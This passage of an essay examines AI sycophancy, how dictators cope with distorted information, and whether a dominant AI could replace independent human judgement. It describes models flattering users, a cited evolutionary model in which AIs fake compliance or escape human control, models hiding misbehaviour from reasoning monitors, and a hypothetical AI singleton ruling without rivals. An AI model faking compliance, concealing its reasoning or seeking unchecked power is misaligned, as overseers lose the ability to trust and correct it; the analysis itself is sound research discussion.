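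The outward pattern can still look much the same, with users who discourage disagreement getting less of it whether or not anyone is afraid of them. In the Meta tests, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages whose writers seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0 percent when the writers seemed open to it.

### Control or the wrong reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured rates of sycophancy ranging from almost zero to nearly half, although every company whose models they tested could retrain them at will. If control itself caused sycophancy, these models should show similar rates. Some of the difference may reflect how well each model recognises a false claim, but such a range is hard to explain by ownership.

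Changing the training can also reduce sycophancy while leaving control over the model unchanged. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes additional training on examples in which the truth of a statement did not depend on the user's opinion. Models had agreed with plainly wrong sums when the user did, and the larger ones stopped after this training. The improvement was smaller on questions without a correct answer, where models repeated the user's opinion up to 10 percent less often.

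Training on checkable answers goes further, because it takes the user's approval out of the reward. A developer can run code to see whether it works, or use a program to check each step of a proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that a checker that favours wrong answers has a fixable fault, while a reward model that favours agreement may accurately record what people like. This contrast is theoretical, and they did not test the two methods against each other.

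An AI system can still learn to agree inappropriately when a machine replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write marking schemes for attractive values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. After training on schemes that emphasised 20 such values, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, against 36.9 percent when the schemes emphasised their opposites. The difference is modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

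So the immediate cause is the reward, not the power to impose one. But many of the questions on which a powerful agent most needs honest advice, such as whether its plan is wise or its goals are worth pursuing, have no answer that can be checked. For those questions, someone's approval has to serve as the reward, and the party in control decides whose. It can choose raters who disagree with it, but nobody can force it to.

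### What a model's account of itself is worth

A model's statements about its own states or objections are particularly hard to assess. If a developer has trained a model so that it would deny objecting to its work whether or not it did, the denial is as uninformative as the praise that slaves gave their masters in Douglass's account.

A model's complaints can also be false warnings. Human writing contains many stories about unhappy robots, so a model might complain simply because it has learned to imitate them. But a developer who trains the complaints away may lose real warnings along with the false ones.

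In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make such reports more informative. Developers would train a model to answer questions about itself whose answers they can check, such as how it will behave in a given situation, but not questions about consciousness or feelings. If the model learned to describe itself accurately in general, its answers to those harder questions might deserve some weight. Researchers could also test whether those answers stayed consistent across contexts.

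Later experiments give this idea limited support. Felix Binder and colleagues found in *Looking Inward* (2024) that a model could learn to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same record of that behaviour, though only on simple tasks. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best models correctly reported the concept about 20 percent of the time. Models may therefore have some access to their internal states. But the researchers in both experiments knew the right answers and could check the models' responses against them, which nobody can do when a model reports whether it objects to its treatment.

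### When stronger penalties backfire

A developer that can't rely on an AI system's account of itself might watch what it does and penalise bad behaviour more heavily. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) presents a model in which this can make matters worse. The model treats AI systems as an evolving population and doesn't depend on what any of them wants or believes. Copies multiply when people deploy and fund them, and families of systems that multiply faster become more common.

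In the part of the model about human control, there are four fixed types of AI:

- A *self-directed* AI puts all its resources into its own spread.
- A *compliant* AI really does help people, which lowers its growth by a fraction *c*.
- A *display* AI is self-directed but pays a different price to look compliant.
- An *escape* AI pays to spread outside human control.

People cut the growth of any AI they judge to be self-directed by a fraction *π*, but they misjudge self-directed and compliant systems with probability *ε*. Display and escape avoid the penalty altogether. In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 10 percent of growth, display 15 percent and escape 20 percent, and people make mistakes 10 percent of the time. The growth of each type, relative to an AI with no costs or penalties, is then:

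| Penalty *π* | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Self-direction still does best under a weak penalty, and compliance does best only under a moderate one, with *π* between about 0.12 and 0.56. A severe penalty favours display, because people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake and each mistake then does more harm.

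Better judgement helps more than harsher punishment. If people made mistakes 5 percent of the time instead of 10, compliance would prevail at every penalty above about 0.11, including the maximum. But if looking compliant reduced growth by only 11 percent, no penalty would make compliance prevail at the original 10 percent error rate.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that display always avoids the penalty. The four types also can't change, and this part of the model leaves out rewards for good behaviour and sudden failures. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, but they cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised misbehaviour visible in models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

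Success under control may not last either. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's growth by 5 percent, and people stop both penalising and rewarding its behaviour. After 50 generations of AI, which could span one human generation, the ratio of fully compliant systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8 percent of its starting value.

Lo and Zhao also describe how helpful behaviour can survive without penalties. Systems in the same family share software and hardware, so a single failure can disable all of them. If people are more willing to restore systems that have helped them, helpfulness acts as insurance. With a 2 percent chance of such a failure in each generation and a 10 percent disadvantage from helping, selection favours a family that helps people a fifth of the time. This assumes that people always restore the right systems and that the AIs can't restore themselves.

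That insurance is no longer worth having if people too often restore the wrong systems. With the same numbers, people have to treat at least 86 percent of systems correctly for selection to favour any helpfulness. The insurance also loses its value once AIs can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. Dependence on people therefore helps only while people can tell which systems have actually helped them, and it may not help for long.

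### Room for open objection

Some developers have published rules that allow a model to disagree. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, lets Claude express disagreement openly and refuse as a conscientious objector, but not resist its overseers through deception or sabotage. In 2025, the company had also let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

An objection that a model can make openly is more useful than one that training has removed. But Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, which acknowledges that Claude's endorsement of it is therefore not strong evidence that the company has got things right. Claude's disagreement should be more informative, since the training pushes towards agreement. It would be less informative if Claude had learned from the constitution which objections a thoughtful model is supposed to raise. Developers could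 learn more by keeping some questions out of training and recording a model's objections before they train it again.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let its human testers' misgivings block a release even when users like the product. Under that rule, the testers who thought the April update felt slightly off could have stopped it. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can withdraw it, so its testers still depend on the company's willingness to listen.

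## How rulers cope with bad information and whether it costs them power

OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days and lost little. Nicolae Ceauşescu could not undo his mistake when a crowd in Bucharest jeered him on 21 December 1989. He knew that some Romanians were in revolt, because his soldiers had shot protesters in the city of Timişoara a few days before, but he had misjudged the mood in the capital. The next day the army changed sides, and he fled by helicopter.

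His fall fits Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma, but Stalin and Mao frightened their subjects at least as much and died in office. Gehlbach and colleagues offer an explanation in which repression has two opposite effects. It makes public support harder to judge, because unhappy people pretend to support the ruler. It also makes a crackdown cheaper, because the ruler already employs the security forces.

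### Why moderate repression can be the most dangerous

In their model, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor his opponents know which. Suppose both sides put the chance that he is popular at 0.3. Three things then happen in order:

1. The public either cheers the ruler or doesn't. People always cheer a popular ruler. They cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression.
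2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. If he does, he is certain to survive, but he gives up part of what power is worth to him.
3. The opposition decides whether to challenge him. Winning power is worth 1 to it and a challenge costs 0.4. The challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and hasn't mobilised.

If nobody cheers, everyone can tell that the ruler is unpopular, so he mobilises and survives. If people do cheer, the chance that he really is popular is

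0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

The opposition won't challenge the ruler if this probability is at least 0.6, because a challenge would then have at most a 0.4 chance of success, which is too low to make it worthwhile. The probability is at least 0.6 as long as *q* is below about 0.29. Above that level, the opposition stops believing the cheers, and the ruler must either order a crackdown he may not need or do nothing and risk being overthrown.

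Gehlbach and colleagues leave open how quickly crackdowns get cheaper as repression rises. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a crackdown costs 1 − *q*. Three rulers would then fare as follows:

| *q* | Chance that cheering is genuine | Cost of a crackdown | What happens after cheering | Overall chance of losing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.8 | No crackdown and no challenge | 0 |
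| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.6 | No crackdown, and the opposition challenges | 28% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | A crackdown and no challenge | 0 |

The moderately repressive ruler, with *q* at 0.4, could guarantee his survival by using force, but he would keep only 0.4 of what power is worth. If he does nothing, he has a 0.52 chance of keeping all of it, so he takes that chance. He turns out to be unpopular 28 percent of the time, even though people had cheered him. The very repressive ruler knows least about what people think, but he loses so little by using force that he uses it every time and never falls.

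In the model, whether a ruler would choose to frighten people less depends on how strong a police state he can build. After subtracting the cost of force, his best average while his opponents still believe the cheering is about 0.64, with *q* just below 0.29. If he can push *q* above 0.64, he does better by relying on force all the time. If he can't, he should keep *q* just below 0.29. The loss of information therefore constrains a ruler with limited means of repression, but not one with a powerful enough police force.

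The model favours the very repressive ruler by assuming that his soldiers always obey him, his crackdowns always work, and repression doesn't make anyone hate him more. Ceauşescu's soldiers, however, stopped obeying him. The model also assumes that rulers discount cheering by the right amount, whereas Ceauşescu's visible shock suggests that he had believed it. A ruler who makes that mistake can end up gambling without knowing it.

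### What rulers use instead of free speech

Many autocrats hold elections that they expect to win but could lose. In the model, such an election can help a ruler more than knowing how popular he is. The moderately repressive ruler averages 0.47. If he privately knew whether he was popular, he could save force for when he needed it, and his average would rise to 0.58. A well-managed election would raise it to 0.67.

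The ruler arranges to win the election every time if he is popular, and about 71 percent of the time if he is unpopular but people have cheered him anyway. A victory then leaves his opponents 60 percent sure that he is popular, which is just enough to keep them at home. The election lowers his overall chance of losing power from 28 percent to 8 percent.

This requires an election that the ruler can't falsify once he sees the count. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that a ruler limits his ability to do so beforehand, for instance when he decides which opponents may stand and where observers may work. They mention Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile as rulers who had to step down after losing a vote. Ceauşescu allowed only candidates from a single "national front", so he could neither get a warning from his elections nor use them to persuade anyone else.

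Elections don't necessarily make a regime gentler, as Gehlbach and colleagues stress in the version published in 2026. In the same example, a ruler who can't raise *q* above 0.6 would stop at 0.29 without elections. With them he would raise it to 0.5, because fear makes public cheering less credible and an election victory restores some of that credibility. A slightly stronger ruler, able to reach 0.66, would go that high without elections but only to 0.5 with them.

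Elections give a ruler a rough idea of how many people are discontented, but they don't show which officials are stealing. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that dictators tolerate a partly free press because journalists expose bad officials, which gives the rest a reason to do their jobs. But the same reports also inform the public. A ruler with oil revenue depends less on competent administration, so he has less reason to take that risk. The economists found that media freedom was lower in countries with more oil, especially outside democracies. Oil money also pays for police and censors, which may explain part of the pattern.

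Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014) models a ruler who lets journalists investigate local officials when the public is fairly calm and restricts them when tension rises. The reporting helps him control corruption, and the restrictions keep people from discovering how many others are angry. But they also mean he learns less about his officials when their failures are most likely to cause trouble.

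Censors can also distinguish between complaining and organising. Censorship in China allows criticism of the government but silences collective expression, according to research by King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts listed in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Government Information Controls* (King, 2024). Such censorship comes close to letting a ruler hear about everything except threats to his own position, but the information he gets is still patchy. ProMarket reports on a study of Weibo, a Chinese social media service, which found that only a third of officials charged with corruption had ever appeared in a post about corruption. Some of the others may have been no more corrupt than their colleagues, since officials can face charges for political reasons.

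Communist governments also collected information in private. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), Martin Dimitrov distinguishes information that people volunteer, mainly in letters of complaint, from information that the state collects through informants and secret police. A complaint about a broken boiler is usually honest, because the writer wants it fixed. But people keep writing only if they expect an answer, so a fall in complaints may mean they have given up on the government rather than that they are content. Informants can hear what nobody would put in a letter, though they can invent things to settle a score or please their handlers.

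East Germany shows how little such knowledge may help. Its secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of about 16 million people. In 1989 the Stasi told the leadership that discontent was widespread, and the government still fell that autumn. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Susanne Lohmann's argument that ordinary East Germans understood how widespread the discontent was only once people were in the streets. The leaders couldn't prevent that discovery with their secret files, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to send troops.

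Most dictators who fall are overthrown by insiders. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings about one in ten. A ruler can learn much about the public from elections, newspapers and complaints, but little about what his generals say to each other. The generals also know better than anyone how his informants work.

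### Can AI read a frightened public?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari predicted in 2018 that AI would solve much of this problem. He argued that dictatorships had suffered in the twentieth century from trying to gather all information in one place, but that machine learning might turn this into a decisive advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, disagreed, arguing that officials whose careers depend on statistics will manipulate them, and that a system that learns from manipulated statistics will repeat the distortion. They added that dictatorships have few open critics who could point out such errors before they compound. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes these arguments as "plausibility claims" and reports on a study that tested one of them.

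*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, finds that AI censors less accurately where there is more repression, and that the drop in accuracy is larger during political crises. Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* He used 10 million Weibo posts, which he scored with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content.

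A censorship system is trained on examples of forbidden speech. If people have stopped writing what they think, there are few examples, and many of those use coded language. In a crisis, people suddenly write things openly that rarely appeared in the training data. Adding more Weibo posts to that data barely improved accuracy, because they had the same gaps. According to Farrell, accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, who had written more freely.

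Censored text can also distort what an AI system learns about politics. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. They trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. Word embeddings represent a word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two encyclopedias produced very different associations for ideas such as democracy, freedom and collective action. If an official asked a system trained only on the censored text what people think about protest, the answer would be close to the government's own view.

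Yang's result is good evidence that repression makes automated censorship worse, but censorship doesn't have to be very accurate to keep a government in power. A commenter on Farrell's essay points out that China's one-party state has lasted since 1949 without very good data on what people think, relying on local officials and ordinary informants. The problem may also be smaller for newer language models, because their developers train them on text from around the world, much of it uncensored.

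Human reviewers can also fill gaps in automated censorship. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how discussion of the remarks spread on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One user of the messaging app WeChat found that his joke about immortality had vanished from his phone and never reached his colleague. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, says that AI does the first scan and human reviewers still decide ambiguous cases. He thinks foreign data is only partly useful to the censors, because the coded language on Chinese platforms differs from what people write abroad.

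### False alarms

Censors look for forbidden messages, but a security service may want to find dangerous people before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this involves a trade-off that better software can't remove. Any such system needs a threshold for calling someone a risk, and a low threshold catches many harmless people while a high one misses real opponents.

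Suppose a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly, and one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime. In a city of a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 real threats. It also flags 9,999 harmless people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct.

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A second police check that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 98 real threats and 100 harmless people flagged, so about half the flags would be genuine. In practice, the two checks would probably share some mistakes, particularly if they used the same data.

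A government can also investigate the people it flags without arresting them all. One scan of China's 1.4 billion people would produce about 14 million flags. If each took an hour to review, 7,000 full-time analysts could review them all in a year. A weekly scan that produced new false alarms each time would require about 370,000 analysts. That would be difficult but possible for a large state, and AI might do much of the reviewing.

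The danger to the regime is greater when a flag automatically restricts someone. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Some people got red codes and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan reportedly turned people's codes red to stop them travelling to protest about frozen deposits at rural banks. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules up to then.

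Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", because the government tightened its controls until they provoked a backlash and then abruptly loosened them. The episode is weak evidence about predictive AI, because the Henan officials seem to have misused the codes deliberately and people had plenty of reasons to resent lockdowns even without software errors. The protests do show that public anger can force a powerful government to change a policy. But the authorities also detained some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests, and the party stayed in power.

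### Recognising faces and enforcing orders

AI may help rulers control people even when it can't reveal what they think. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China’s Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*.

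The unrest data come from a database of news reports, so some of the decline could reflect better censorship. Governments worried about unrest may also have hired more police when they bought the software. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether AI helps an autocracy keep order, and it suggests that AI does help. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* cites a compatible finding by Xu Xu (2020) that digital surveillance makes repression more targeted, so a dictator needs to spend less on buying people's support.

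Yang's findings don't contradict this. A camera can identify someone at a protest without information about their beliefs, so self-censorship does little to prevent this. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly accept that AI can identify known suspects but doubt that it can pick out future opponents from a whole population.

Facial recognition makes it easier for a ruler to crack down, but it doesn't help him tell whether people who cheer him mean it. In the model of Gehlbach and colleagues, the moderately repressive ruler gambles instead of using force because a crackdown would lose him 60 percent of what power is worth to him. If AI reduced that loss to below about 48 percent, he would use force and never be overthrown, even though he would know no more than before about what people wanted.

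Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because the people a regime relies on for coercion can shirk, disobey or defect. Ceauşescu's army did all three within about a day. A ruler with better surveillance could watch his soldiers more closely, but he would still need other people to act against them if they refused his orders.

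A ruler with enough reliable armed robots would no longer have to worry about soldiers' loyalty, although he would depend on whoever could reprogram the robots. An AI that commanded its own machines might not have that weakness. Disobedient enforcers have probably ended more dictatorships than bad information has, so we may overestimate the danger to a ruler who doesn't need human enforcers if we judge by history.

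### Who paid for the mistakes

Mao's career is the strongest counterexample to the view that rulers lose power because they are ill-informed. He recovered his authority after the famine and kept it until he died of natural causes in 1976. His rival Liu Shaoqi died in detention in 1969.

Iran's government survived a different kind of failure in January 2026. It had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women went on breaking it, and the cameras didn't stop the largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived the uprising through live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000. A government that had badly misjudged its people could still keep power by force, as the very repressive ruler does in the model, and the protesters suffered most of the harm.

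Subjects also pay for the security forces. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, about 12 percent more than its official military budget. He hopes this spending will become hard to sustain as growth slows. But it was a little over 1 percent of China's economic output that year, or about 950 yuan per person. A government could afford that for a long time, even if the estimate, which comes from a rival state, is too low.

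War is a better test, because a foreign army doesn't depend on the ruler's goodwill and his subordinates can't conceal a lost city for long. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that personalist rulers, whom nobody in their own regime can easily hold to account, started more conflicts than civilian leaders who answered to a strong party. They were also more likely to lose the wars they started. This is what one would expect if they surrounded themselves with flatterers who told them victory would be easy.

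But personalist rulers were also less likely to lose office after a defeat. A ruler who expects to stay in office after losing a war has a reason to take risks even with perfect information, and men who took power by violence may be more inclined to use violence again. Weeks's results therefore show that many such rulers could make serious mistakes and keep their jobs, but not how much of their poor record comes from bad advice.

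Saddam Hussein, for example, invaded Iran in 1980 and fought a ruinous eight-year war. He invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost that war within months, but he stayed in power for another twelve years, until the United States invaded Iraq and removed him.

### Armies that cannot report or decide

Dictators who fear a coup often weaken their own armies on purpose. Caitlin Talmadge studied the effects in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). These rulers promote officers for loyalty rather than skill, limit training, make commanders wait for permission from the top, and discourage them from talking to one another. This makes a coup harder to plan, but it also makes the army worse at fighting. For example, a battalion commander who can't speak directly to the next battalion will be slow to learn that the enemy has broken through beside him.

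Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. North Vietnam was a dictatorship too, but its leaders had less to fear from their officers and let them run an effective army. The damage therefore came from how rulers protected themselves, not simply from the lack of elections.

In Iraq, Saddam changed course when the harm from his methods became large enough. They had protected him from his generals but produced poor results against Iran. After the Iranians captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he loosened his control over part of the army, especially the Republican Guard, allowing more realistic training and giving some commanders more freedom. In April 1988 the Iraqis retook Faw in less than two days.

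This comes close to showing a binding cost. Saddam could see the damage his controls were doing, and under the pressure of war he gave some of them up. But he relaxed them only where he needed better fighting, which gave a few officers more freedom, and he kept his hold on everyone else. Once the war was over, he restored much of his control over the army. Slaveholders were similarly selective when they rewarded skilled workers and whipped others.

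Loosening control can also end badly for the ruler. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev let newspapers criticise officials and discuss the country's failures, partly because he worried that the Soviet Union was falling behind the West. He hoped to use the criticism to improve the system, but it showed people how many others were dissatisfied. By the end of 1991 he had lost office and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Economic trouble and nationalism also had a lot to do with this. Still, a dictator could reasonably conclude from this that censorship is safer for him, even if it leaves him less informed.

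### Why rivals matter

A ruler's mistakes waste what he has, but they usually threaten his position only when someone else can take advantage of them, as Iran's army could with Saddam's. Suppose bad information holds a country's growth to 2 percent a year while its neighbour grows at 4 percent. If they start out equal, the neighbour's economy will be about twice as large after 35 years, and it may be able to afford a much stronger army. The ruler's own economy will also have doubled in that time, so without the neighbour he might consider himself a great success.

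Rivals also make ignorance easier to notice. People can compare their lives with those across the border, as East Germans did by watching West German television. The ruler can make the same comparison. A commenter on Farrell's essay recalls an old joke that, after communism took over the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist to find out what things should cost.

Yang's experiment with Twitter posts is a modern version of this. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that data from democracies provides valuable information for repressive AI. Autocracies may therefore get part of what they know about their own people from freer countries they don't control. A state that conquered those countries would remove its most dangerous enemies but also lose that source of information.

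A singleton would be in this position permanently. With no rival to exploit its errors, it could be badly wrong about its subjects for a very long time without losing power. But it would have no outside country to learn from and no defeats in war to reveal its mistakes. It would probably know less than any past ruler about what its subjects really thought, unless it had some other way to find out.

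Every ruler whom Weeks, Talmadge and Svolik studied had foreign rivals and human subordinates who might turn on him, so their evidence may overstate the risk to an AI singleton that has neither. Errors about the physical world could still destroy it, because a disease or a failing power system does damage even when there is no rival to take advantage.

Having no rivals would also remove one reason for repression. Rulers often silence critics because a foreign enemy might support them, or because a divided country looks easier to attack. A singleton would have less to fear from letting people speak, provided they couldn't build a rival themselves. It might set aside a free region to learn from, but the people there would still live under its power, so they might not speak freely.

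## Whether an AI could replace independent human judgement

An AI that ruled without rivals might try to build its own critics. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such an AI could design advisers more varied than people are.

Whether an AI could replace independent human judgement depends on what makes that judgement independent. Suppose an AI plans to dam a river. A hydrologist might catch a mistake in the plan because she has flood records that the AI lacks. Someone with the same records as the AI might catch it by analysing them differently. A farmer who lives below the dam might catch it because he has a reason to keep looking after everyone else has stopped. These people differ from the AI in their data, reasoning and interests respectively, and an AI might reproduce one of these differences without the others.

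An AI would gain almost no independent judgement by copying itself. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), errors made by copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

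Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

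Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when they were wrong, even after accounting for whether the same company had made the models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a more careful measure. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain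 the trend.

Those models are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent ones. They asked models which of two answers was better and compared the replies with a trusted key. The frontier models were the most accurate, and the open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much smaller. These are the results for 400 pairs of answers:

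| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three of the best models, from three competing companies, therefore gave little more independent evidence than one.

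Mistakes in the key could explain much of this. If the key is wrong about a pair, every model that judges the pair correctly appears to have made the same error. Suppose 4 percent of the key is wrong and each model, independently, makes real mistakes 4 percent of the time. The models' apparent accuracy would be about 92 percent, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real mistakes were uncorrelated. Nobody has shown that the key is that bad, but shared errors among very accurate models are harder to measure than the table suggests.

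The last row matters more for whether people could be useful to a superintelligence. The errors of a frontier model and an open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five much weaker models to the six frontier ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote, although part of the gain may have come from breaking ties, which Hossain and colleagues counted as wrong. The three best models did better still on their own. But on a second set of 300 pairs, where those three were right only 71 percent of the time on average, the mixed group beat them by 71.3 percent to 68.0. So a weaker mind can improve a stronger one's judgement if it makes different errors, but it helps much only if the stronger one is wrong fairly often.

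Goel and colleagues found something similar in training. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had specialised in a task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent, which was higher than the smaller models' accuracy. They improved most on tasks where the two models had initially made different mistakes. This relationship weakened when Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy, but it didn't disappear.

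### Mistakes that every critic misses

It would matter more to a dominant AI how often all of its critics miss the same mistake than how often two of them do. The average correlation between pairs of critics isn't enough to determine how often they all miss the same one. Suppose three critics each miss half of an AI's mistakes, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. All three might still miss the same quarter of its mistakes, or there might be no mistake that all three miss.

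Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this directly with 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, every model was wrong about the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 percent. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. The number of cases is small, though, and a few may again reflect a faulty answer key.

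Even when one critic is right, the AI has to identify which one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong answer, and so outvoted the correct ones.

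This evidence doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because none of these companies was trying to build models that make different mistakes from other companies' models. The companies train their models on much of the same text and compete on the same tests. A superintelligence that wanted variety could give its advisers different designs and train them on different data.

An AI that tried to replace independent human judgement with several models would probably have to build those models separately, since instructions alone do little to make their errors independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. Using different models helped most, and changing the instructions made almost no difference. Majority voting still gave less than half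 the improvement that independent failures would have given.

Researchers also don't know exactly what causes the shared errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* attributes them to training on preferences, but when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly. Without knowing the cause, a designer could easily give all its advisers the same fault.

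### Questions without a right answer

AI advisers can also lack variety on questions that have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many companies mostly compared it to a river.

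*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores are less alarming than they look. Two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. But when Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of the answers still compared time to a river. Pairs of the models' answers also scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of answers with different ideas.

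Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked the model to be more original, for instance by telling it that it was a poet who avoids clichés. The wording became much more varied, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been due to chance.

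### What an archive can replace

An AI might keep what people wrote before it took control and learn from that. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed the danger of learning from AI output instead. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

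Unusual material disappears early in this process, as *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) explains. Suppose 1 percent of people hold a certain view, and each model learns from 100 random statements by the one before it. The first 100 statements have a 37 percent chance of containing no example of the view. If they contain none, the model never expresses the view and no later model can recover it. Real training sets are vastly larger, but they also contain views far rarer than 1 in 100. People who hold one of those rarer views may be the only ones who can see an AI's mistakes.

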